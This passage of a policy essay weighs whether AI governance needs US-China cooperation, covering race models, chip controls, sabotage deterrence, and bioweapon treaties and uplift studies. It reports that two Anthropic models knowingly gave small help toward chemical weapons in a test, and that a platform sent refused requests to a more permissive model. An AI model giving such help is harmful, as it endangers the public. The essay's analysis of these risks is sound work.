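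With the original values and a front-runner that has an 88% chance of winning, the front-runner pauses regardless of its rival once *C* passes about 1.4. The laggard does not pause until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values is Subversion, where the front-runner pauses and the laggard keeps racing. A columnist in The New Indian Express calls Amodei's September essay "a Subversion document" because Amodei assumes that China will not stop and wants export controls to keep it behind. The columnist says that in this model Subversion ends when the laggard fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support this, since a wider gap raises the laggard's threshold. But a wider gap also makes the laggard less likely to win. If the front-runner's chance of winning rises from 88% to 98%, the risk of catastrophe under Subversion falls from 5.7% to 1.1%. Export controls would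 not persuade the laggard to stop, but on these assumptions they would make its racing less dangerous.

However, the model optimistically assumes that when both states pause, one of them still wins superintelligence safely. A real halt might last for decades and deliver nothing, in which case restraint would be worth less than it is in the model. Roussel and colleagues describe the pause as temporary, but their model does not account for how long it lasts.

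*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how a race unfolds over time. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Once the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. If it is moderate, racing and "pacing", in which the leader waits for safety to catch up, are both stable. If it is high, only pacing is stable. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms in the model care only about profit, so players who also cared about harm to the public would hold back sooner.

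Hidden progress makes restraint harder in their model, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. But Armstrong's teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only frighten them. Players who move repeatedly can speed up in response when a rival does, and this deters the rival, but only if they notice in time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same point about treaties. The first side to break an agreement has perhaps an even chance of winning the resulting race if the other side detects the violation quickly, and a much better chance if detection is slow. Rivals cannot judge a laboratory's progress by its products alone, as the unreleased prototype behind the Hugging Face attack shows.

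### The invented numbers

These models cannot show which game the United States and China are playing, because nobody has measured *D*, *C* or the value of victory, and modest changes to the numbers alter the answer. If mutual restraint in the two-state game were worth 50 instead of 60, perhaps because it delayed new medicines, the prisoner's dilemma would persist until *D* reached 333. Below *D* = 50, both states would prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so there would be nothing for a treaty to fix.

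The 15% in the Leuven model is also a choice, and Roussel and colleagues could have defended 5% or 25% about as well. They point to surveys in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5%, while 38% to 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale.

The models also differ on how laggards behave. In the Leuven model, the temptation to race grows as a state falls further behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is not very capable leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. Negotiators would especially like to know how China would be likely to respond to a larger American lead, but the models do not settle that question.

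A state is also not a single player, since presidents face elections and companies have rivals at home. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing games about the future of AI, describes races between companies, between companies with state backing, and between states directly. A two-state model leaves out most of this, but such models can still refute the general claims that shared concern about safety guarantees restraint and that rivalry makes a race inevitable.

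### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Leaders' public statements suggest what values they would put into such a game. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins", as AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports. The New Indian Express notes that this amounts to setting the winner's advantage at its maximum. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said that nothing else would matter if China got ahead.

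In the two-state game, such a belief could be represented by giving a lone racer 140 and its rival −20, instead of 100 and 20. Both turning points would then double, to 533 and 1,600. A state that put *D* at 500 and was ready to trust its rival would now be in a prisoner's dilemma, even if it feared a catastrophe as much as before. Trump also accepted that there could be guardrails but said that critics were raising dangers that "won't happen". A leader who thought a catastrophe only a tenth as likely as the game assumes would have turning points ten times as high. However, Trump was about to meet Xi, and a president has reason to sound willing to race before a negotiation.

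Amodei called the rivalry between the two countries the hardest dilemma for any limit on the speed of AI development, because supremacy would bring such great economic and military gains, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge avertismentele privind pericolele AI şi spune că riscurile sunt exagerate*. He also told the Security Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, Yeni Şafak reports.

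Bengio rejected the companies' excuse at the same meeting. In the text he published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he calls the race one "where everyone loses." The companies say they would slow down if they could, and he answers, "They can," but adds that nobody should count on them to do so. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, had already made a similar point from the opposite political side. According to Qazinform's *Trump dismisses AI fears amid China race*, he told the companies to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission.

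Bengio and Sacks are right that a company can slow down, but how much it would sacrifice depends on the value of *D* in the game. At *D* = 100, a player that restrains itself against a racing rival gives up 35 points, while at *D* = 1000 it gains 10. According to the LessWrong post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. If they also think a catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, the post's formula implies that they should prefer to stop whenever they are confident that their rivals will too.

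The US government could pass a law that binds all American AI companies, which would give each one confidence that the others will also hold back. No government above the United States and China could do the same for them, so a state that says it is trapped in a race has a better excuse than a company does. That excuse stops being good once the rival state makes an offer that the first state can verify.

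## Could the United States, or a group of allies, manage without China?

The US government thinks it can manage without China because it leads in AI and can regulate its own companies whenever it chooses. Others propose that democracies make rules first, rely on the influence of a large market, or threaten to sabotage any project that goes too far. None of these strategies requires China to sign an agreement. If one of them could keep the gravest risks low, the strong form of the claim that AI governance needs international cooperation would be false.

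### Keep the lead and govern at home

Michael Kratsios told an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the United States rejects global governance of AI because bureaucracy and central control would hold the technology back. Trump's main reason is that the United States leads in AI. After Xi's visit in September, he said the country would not be "putting on brakes" and that a leader doesn't "open it up" to others, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, Scott Bessent called the US lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

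The argument for this is reasonable. Chatham House, a London think tank, writes that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. A treaty without such inspections might restrain only the side that obeyed it. A lead is also useful. If American models can find a flaw in widely used software months before any freely available model can, the software's owners have that time to repair it.

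The US government has also shown that it can restrict its own companies' models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI limited the first release of another model at the government's request. So even without a treaty, the United States already has something like the licensing that Bengio asked the Security Council for.

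But Anthropic could withdraw its models only because it had kept the weights and could cut off its customers. Nobody can withdraw a Chinese open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Strict orders to American companies also reduce the lead this strategy relies on, so the strategy's value depends on how large that lead is.

### How many months of caution would the lead buy?

Trump put the American lead at a year to a year and a half, and said some people put it at two. Most measurements give a shorter lead. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by four to fourteen months between 2023 and late 2025, and by seven on average. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder's *China is falling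 behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek considered the model roughly equal to much newer American ones. It also reports that CAISI sees the gap widening, while Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, finds it roughly constant.

The gap in cyberattack skills has narrowed. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap for open-weight models had been six to ten months. According to MeriTalk, Stanford's AI Index found that the top American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and that the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025. Epoch's index, however, has never ranked a Chinese model first. The size of the lead evidently depends a good deal on the choice of tests, and a percentage on a test does not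 convert into months.

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, partly from satellite images, that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (an older Nvidia chip used as a common unit) and will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

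That comparison is between two sites, and China has far more compute than the Horinger site alone. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute estimates that the United States still has about sixteen times as much compute for training, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. One reason is distillation (training a model on a better one's answers).

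Suppose American developers are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *r* of their present speed, while Chinese developers keep their present speed. The Americans then lose 1 − *r* months of their lead every month, so the Chinese developers catch up after *L*/(1 − *r*) months.

| Estimate | Lead in months | Months until China draws level, at half speed | At three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
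| AISI, cyber skills of open-weight models | 4–7 | 8–14 | 16–28 |
| Institute for Progress | 6.5 | 13 | 26 |
| Epoch AI, average for 2023–2025 | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Trump | 12–18 | 24–36 | 48–72 |

A partial slowdown can last longer than a complete stop, but it gives safety researchers no more extra time. Fourteen months at half speed produce seven months' worth of progress, so researchers gain seven months, the same as from a seven-month stop. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. By most of these measurements, the American lead is too short to provide that time, though by Trump's it is just about long enough.

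The real figure could be higher or lower. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, they would also slow down once American companies stopped releasing better models. But an American president probably wouldn't let the lead fall to zero. If the government insisted on keeping a three-month lead, a seven-month lead would allow only four months of caution.

A lead may not give the United States even those months of caution. Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks Americans exaggerate China's other advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn the extra power into compute. Of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019,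 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development. One way to get further ahead is recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to slow down. Trump's position has a simpler version of the same problem, since a government that refuses to slow down won't use its lead for caution, however long the lead is.

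### What chip controls can and cannot do

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. The best chip that Chinese companies can buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, which requires a licence. In a post about prospects for 2028, Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through talent, loopholes and distillation. In more measured testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put Chinese models several months or more behind and said that Chinese laboratories lacked compute because of both export controls and limited capital.

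The US lead in chips looks durable. Huawei's main difficulty is a shortage of the fast memory that AI processors need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte rises from almost threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures would give Nvidia about a hundred times Huawei's output of computing power. Epoch does not expect the gap to close this decade, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

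However, Washington could close much of the gap by changing its policy. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China has ordered few so far, which Bessent attributes to its effort to build its own chips.

China can also get around the controls. Smugglers move chips through Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress expects this rented capacity to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The Commerce Department moved to restrict such renting in November 2026, but it has to be careful because China can retaliate by withholding the rare earths used in missiles and drones, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise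 As AI Superpower* explains. American data centres also use many Chinese components.

Chip controls can therefore probably stop China from overtaking the United States for some years, and they limit how many copies of a model China can run at once. This matters a lot in a military contest but much less to the danger from terrorists, who need only one sufficiently capable model. If a sixteenfold advantage in training compute keeps Chinese models only about half a year behind, a dangerous capability that appears first in the United States will probably appear in China soon afterwards.

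### A coalition of democracies first

Some of these gaps exist because the United States acts alone, and a coalition might close them. In proposals Anthropic published in June 2026, Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, share the economic benefits of AI and defend each other against hostile uses of it. Amodei hopes more and more countries would meet the coalition's standards to join, ideally until it covered the whole world. His September plan would add agreed limits on the rate of progress, some of which would need government support.

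O'Keefe (2024) made a similar proposal in *Chips for Peace*. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that used it peacefully. O'Keefe wants the United States and its allies to commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping states outside the group from undermining those rules, mainly by controlling the supply of chips. The allies are well placed to do this because of their part in the chip supply chain.

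A coalition would let American and European developers slow down together, which would remove the pressure they put on each other. It could also make it harder for Chinese developers to smuggle in chips or rent them abroad. But the coalition could slow down for only about as many months as the United States could alone before losing its lead over China, because the best models are already American. Qian quotes Amodei's admission that this lead limits how much developers in democracies can slow down.

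Such a coalition also needs governments that want it. The United States leads a group called Pax Silica, but Chatham House notes that it rests on supply-chain security and economic advantage, with no commitment to democratic solidarity. Some scholars think that shared interests could eventually hold a coalition together better than shared values. But for now, Trump's trade war has alienated several of the Southeast Asian countries whose data centres Washington would like to police.

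China has reacted badly. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports.

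The newspaper has a point, though it has an obvious interest in making it. In his June text, Amodei says that if the whole world does not join, the coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A Chinese leader who believed that would not willingly stay behind. Joining would also be difficult, because members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and the Chinese Communist Party would probably see this as a demand to change how it governs. O'Keefe's commitments are narrower, so China could accept them more easily later.

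Whether chip controls help or hinder a later agreement depends largely on whether Washington would relax them. They give leverage if China can get better chips by accepting inspections or limits on development. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, it has no reason to make concessions and more reason to suspect that talk of safety is a pretext. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which will gradually make access to American chips less valuable to it. Epoch's projections suggest that this will take years, so the leverage should last well beyond 2028. But an offer of H200s would be worth little when China is hardly buying the ones it can already get. Washington would probably have to offer its best chips, which Amodei most wants to withhold.

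### Rules that spread through the market

The EU has tried a different approach, which relies on companies wanting access to its market. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2020) explains how one region's rules can spread without a treaty. The market must be too valuable for companies to leave, and its regulators must be able and willing to enforce strict rules. The rules must also cover something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. It must also be cheaper for companies to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to make different versions for different places.

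Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. A developer trains a large model once and sells it in many countries, so it would be hard for the developer to follow, in Europe alone, a rule about training. The developer can more easily follow a rule about a chatbot's features in one region, and can also delay a product's release there.

Chatham House finds that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Europe has few frontier companies and little chip manufacturing, so critics say it has no "skin in the game". Countries that might have copied the EU's AI Act have turned away from strict regulation or towards deals with Washington and Beijing, because they want investment and access to the technology. The EU has softened its own approach out of concern for competitiveness and fear of an American backlash. The Act provided €1 billion for enforcement and implementation, while industry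 estimates put the capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $527 billion for 2026.

This evidence is mostly about whether other governments copy European law. Companies have responded somewhat better, since most of the major developers have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice on transparency, safety and security. The code is voluntary, though, and vulnerable to political pressure. Even a perfect Brussels effect would not reach military laboratories, because they have no European customers.

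### Deterrence by sabotage

The remaining strategy does reach military laboratories, because it relies on force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to superintelligence would threaten every rival, because it might use the technology to dominate them or might lose control of it. Rivals would therefore have good reason to stop the project. They could use spies to sabotage a training run, hack a data centre or its power supply, or, as a last resort, destroy the data centre with missiles. The paper's argument is that if every state knows this, none will attempt such a project.

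The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the great powers' position. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that states explain in advance how they would escalate and build data centres away from cities. It also recommends measures to keep chips and model weights from terrorists, whom a threat against data centres would not deter.

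The RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects to the comparison with nuclear weapons. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike a rival that has attacked nobody, and a rival with nuclear weapons might respond with war. *Refining MAIM* (Abecassis, 2025) argues that deterrence needs a clear line, and that states must be able to see a rival approaching it early enough to act.

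It is hard for a state to confirm that a rival is training a dangerous AI model. Satellite images let Epoch estimate how many chips Horinger holds, but they do not show whether those chips are training such a model or answering customers' questions. A state that waited for certainty might act too late, but acting on suspicion might mean bombing an ordinary cloud business. A rival could also spread its training over many sites or protect them underground.

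MAIM fits badly with the American plan to stay ahead. If the United States used recursive self-improvement to extend its lead, China would have the reason for sabotage that the theory describes, and American data centres are as vulnerable as Chinese ones. MAIM also does not really let the United States manage without China, because it works only if both governments recognise the same limit and keep to it. That would be a kind of agreement, even if it were unsigned and had no inspectors.

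### Which risks, and for how long?

The United States needs China's cooperation least for preventing accidents in American laboratories. It can require tests and monitoring there indefinitely if they do not slow its companies much. If they do, most measurements suggest that China would draw level after a total delay of about four to eight months. A coalition could apply the same rules to more laboratories but would not gain much more time.

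An American lead helps most against cyberattacks. Each new generation of American models could give defenders about four to seven months to find and repair weaknesses before open-weight models become as good at exploiting them. This could continue as long as the United States stays ahead and companies make the repairs in time.

The same few months help less against biological weapons. Amodei warned in June that attackers have a much stronger advantage over defenders in biology than in computer security, and producing and distributing a vaccine generally takes longer than updating software. Once those months have passed, American law offers little protection if a foreign developer has published an equally capable model without good safeguards, though European market rules might lead some developers to add them.

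Having better AI models would give the United States and its allies almost no protection if a Chinese laboratory lost control of its own. Chip controls may delay that danger, perhaps by years if building such a system requires enormous amounts of compute, but they don't make the laboratory more careful. The threat of sabotage might discourage the most reckless projects, but it would also risk war. Beyond that, the United States and its allies would depend on the precautions China chose to take.

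## What would states have to promise about weapons that can kill on a mass scale?

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the first agreement Amodei suggested to the Security Council, ought to be easy to reach because the United States, China and almost every other state have already promised not to make such weapons by any means. They would have to promise more if the agreement also covered what their companies let other people do with AI. Any promise about nuclear weapons would have to be more limited, because the United States and China both lawfully own them.

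### What the treaties already forbid

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975 and now has nearly 190 members, including the United States, China and Russia. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), explains that the treaty goes further than the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited only the use of these weapons. Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Article III forbids members to transfer them to anyone or to help another state make them. Article IV requires each member to take the national measures needed to prevent any of this on its territory, but the convention has no inspectors.

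The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains similar promises and does have inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Members declare their relevant chemicals and factories, and the inspectors visit many of the sites. But inspection has limits. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had kept using sarin and chlorine.

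Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, bars governments from helping terrorists and other non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments must also outlaw attempts by such groups to get these weapons, and must control the materials and technology involved. The resolution binds every UN member, including states outside the treaties, but each government largely decides what counts as an effective law.

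The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to help other states get nuclear weapons, and the other members promise not to acquire them. No treaty forbids states from building radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism only requires its members to punish individuals who make or use these weapons.

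### What would a ban on AI add?

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". A government that used an AI system to design a virus for war would therefore break the treaty, just as it would if its scientists had designed the virus. The Chemical Weapons Convention also applies whatever the method. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, concludes that states should amend their existing agreements and may never need a separate one for AI.

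Lewis is largely right about what a state does itself. But a ban could include three different duties, and existing law covers some of them much better than others:

| Duty | Biological and chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons | What an AI agreement could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state does not use AI to build the weapon | Already binding | Does not bind the five recognised nuclear states | A clear rule for work done only on computers |
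| The state does not use AI to help others build it | Already binding | Already binding, but the five may help one another | An explicit mention of models and weights |
| The state makes its companies prevent it | Binding only in general terms | Binding only in general terms | Specific duties for AI developers and sellers of DNA |

The scope of the first duty is unclear, because a scientist can now design an organism without touching one. The US government faced this problem in July 2026, when it prohibited "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives pathogens new or stronger harmful properties. Wain-Hobson (2026) explains in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the policy covers computer work if it results in a dangerous biological agent. Purely computational work is still allowed unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". The White House will also convene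 a group to monitor AI in biology. A weapons treaty might need a stricter rule, since a state could finish a design on a computer and leave the laboratory work until a war.

The third duty would change the most. Amodei's proposal includes it, because he wants to ban companies from letting users make biological weapons with AI, according to Enikos' Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. Article IV and Resolution 1540 arguably require this already, but neither was written with chatbots in mind, and neither indicates which safeguards would be enough.

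### The nuclear exception

The United States and China could not simply extend the first duty to nuclear weapons. Both use computer simulations to design and maintain warheads, and neither is likely to give up better software for that work while the other keeps its arsenal. They could promise to keep people in control of launches and not to use AI to help anyone else get nuclear weapons.

Even the promise not to help other states needs careful wording. If it covered every state, the United States could no longer use AI in its nuclear cooperation with Britain, which dates from 1958. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids this problem by forbidding help only to states that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea count as non-nuclear states under that definition, so helping them would still be banned.

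This narrower promise would do less about existing arsenals, but it could still cover terrorists. Their main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which no AI model can supply. A biological weapon depends much less on rare materials, so knowledge is a larger part of the difficulty.

### Cyberattacks and drone swarms

In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. A large enough swarm of armed drones might fit that definition. A cyberattack fits less well. Hackers could kill many people by shutting down a city's power or water, but they could also use the same break-in only to steal documents.

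A ban on using AI for hacking would fail because the major powers spy on each other through computer networks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign, apparently by Russian intelligence, that used AI at every stage and targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. States could more plausibly agree not to damage hospitals, power grids or water systems, with or without AI. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, and UN members have accepted a voluntary norm against damaging one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. A binding version would be useful, but it would restrict what states attack, not whether they use AI, and it would have to address the difficulty of proving who was responsible.

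Armies also want drone swarms, so a general ban on them would meet more resistance than a ban on biological weapons. States might more easily accept the duty to control companies. Anthropic found a small group of Russian freelancers using Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones. The model on board could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. The group had tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto circuit boards. Anthropic does not think the group was part of the Russian state, though its members claimed to have state funding. If that was true, a promise to keep such help from private groups would not clearly have covered them. A first agreement would probably have to exclude swarms and cyberattacks and cover only weapons that states have already renounced.

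### Does AI help people make biological weapons?

Researchers measure "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from AI compared with other available tools. Novices gain a lot on biology tasks done on a computer. In Zhang (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked on eight sets of problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three.

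The models often scored even higher without the novices. On a test of practical problems in virology, experts scored 22% on average, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices evidently failed to use the models' full abilities, so trials with inexperienced users may understate what a model could contribute if it did more of the work itself.

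In a real laboratory, the benefit was much smaller. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One had the internet, and the other also had leading models from mid-2025 without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

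Only nine people in the trial succeeded, too few to reveal a modest effect, but the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

AI may have helped so little because the models made mistakes. Researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND went through the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Later models would presumably make fewer such mistakes, and the ones in the trial are now about a year and a half old. If the obstacle was instead a lack of manual skill, better models might not remove it soon.

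The largest recent study of attack planning is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, most of them researchers at Amazon. It asked non-experts to plan imaginary chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some planned with a model from the start, some with only a search engine, and some first without the model and then with it. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study confirmed a material benefit from AI only for radiological weapons, which are the only one of the four kinds that no treaty forbids states to build.

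Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial, which compared the help novices got from the American company's new model with the help they got from Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The difference was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

Trained scientists may gain more than novices do. Anthropic believes its 2025 models were clearly too weak to help a sophisticated user much with dangerous biology, but it can no longer say this about its current ones. In February 2026 the company also reported that two of its models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons while operating a computer in a test, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

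Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, still thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk, Enikos reports. Experts worry more about specialised models trained on DNA, some of which can already design viable viruses unknown in nature. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that an agent combined with such a model may have abilities that neither shows when tested alone. No public evidence so far shows that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

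Lewis raises a different doubt, arguing that biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use, and that AI does not change this. He overstates his case when he claims that the only attacks were in "a salad bar and a subway car". Japan used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. His general point still explains why a state with other weapons may have little use for a contagious disease that could infect its own people, but it is less reassuring about a terrorist who does not care who dies.

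The trials therefore do not show that a chatbot can turn a beginner into a bioterrorist. They are still a reason for precaution, because models improve within months and treaties take years.

### Research whose purpose nobody could establish

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used its models for research that could have supported a biological weapons programme. In one case, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever. The research would have made the virus more harmful. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but a military institute was going to carry out this project. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests.

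The filters did not stop all the work. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help. Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted an entire grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour. Two projects on toxins with possible medical uses also went ahead with little interference, because Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices who wanted known weapons.

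Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company doesn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication, nevertheless called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The published evidence does not support such a definite description. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, institutions and most of the biological agents, so outsiders cannot check its suspicions.

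The cases were also unusual. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A government that promised to make its companies prevent weapons work would have to decide how those companies should handle the few doubtful cases. Refusing them all will obstruct some medical research, but if companies allow them all, the promise will not stop a state programme that employs competent scientists.

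### What companies would have to do

Anthropic wants to stop relying on filters alone and give access to its models' strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. Weber also wants to limit such access to trusted researchers. A treaty could require every developer to restrict access in this way. But a developer has to know whom to trust, and a military institute with a good reputation at home may look like a weapons laboratory abroad. American companies would probably exclude many Chinese scientists, and China would have reason to see the rule as another export control.

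The duty would also have to apply to every strong model. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform behind the chikungunya case sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards entirely. A state that took the third duty seriously would therefore have to stop its developers from publishing the weights of any model that could give substantial help with these weapons. This would be a larger concession for China, whose companies make the best open-weight models, though Reflection and other American developers would also object. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from such a rule, which is a reason to have others confirm its evidence about biological risk.

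Developers could not solve the problem just by leaving biology out of an open model. In Anthropic's research, distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, could pass on dangerous biological abilities even when those answers had little to do with biology.

Governments have a second chance to stop a weapon when someone turns a design into physical material. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from companies, many of which voluntarily check both the customer and the sequence. A consortium of American, European and Chinese companies shares a screening database, but its members may account for only about 80% of DNA synthesis, according to an older estimate in Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*. Companies that screen orders also lose business to those that don't. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials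 called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory for some buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security organisation, explains the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers, screen orders, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. New desktop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately, for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

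The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, though bills in both houses of Congress could close that gap. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder but hopes suppliers will apply it to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that older desktop machines are exempt, that the policy applies only in the United States, and that there are other ways to alter a pathogen. The standards agency that will run the system is not guaranteed enough money for it.

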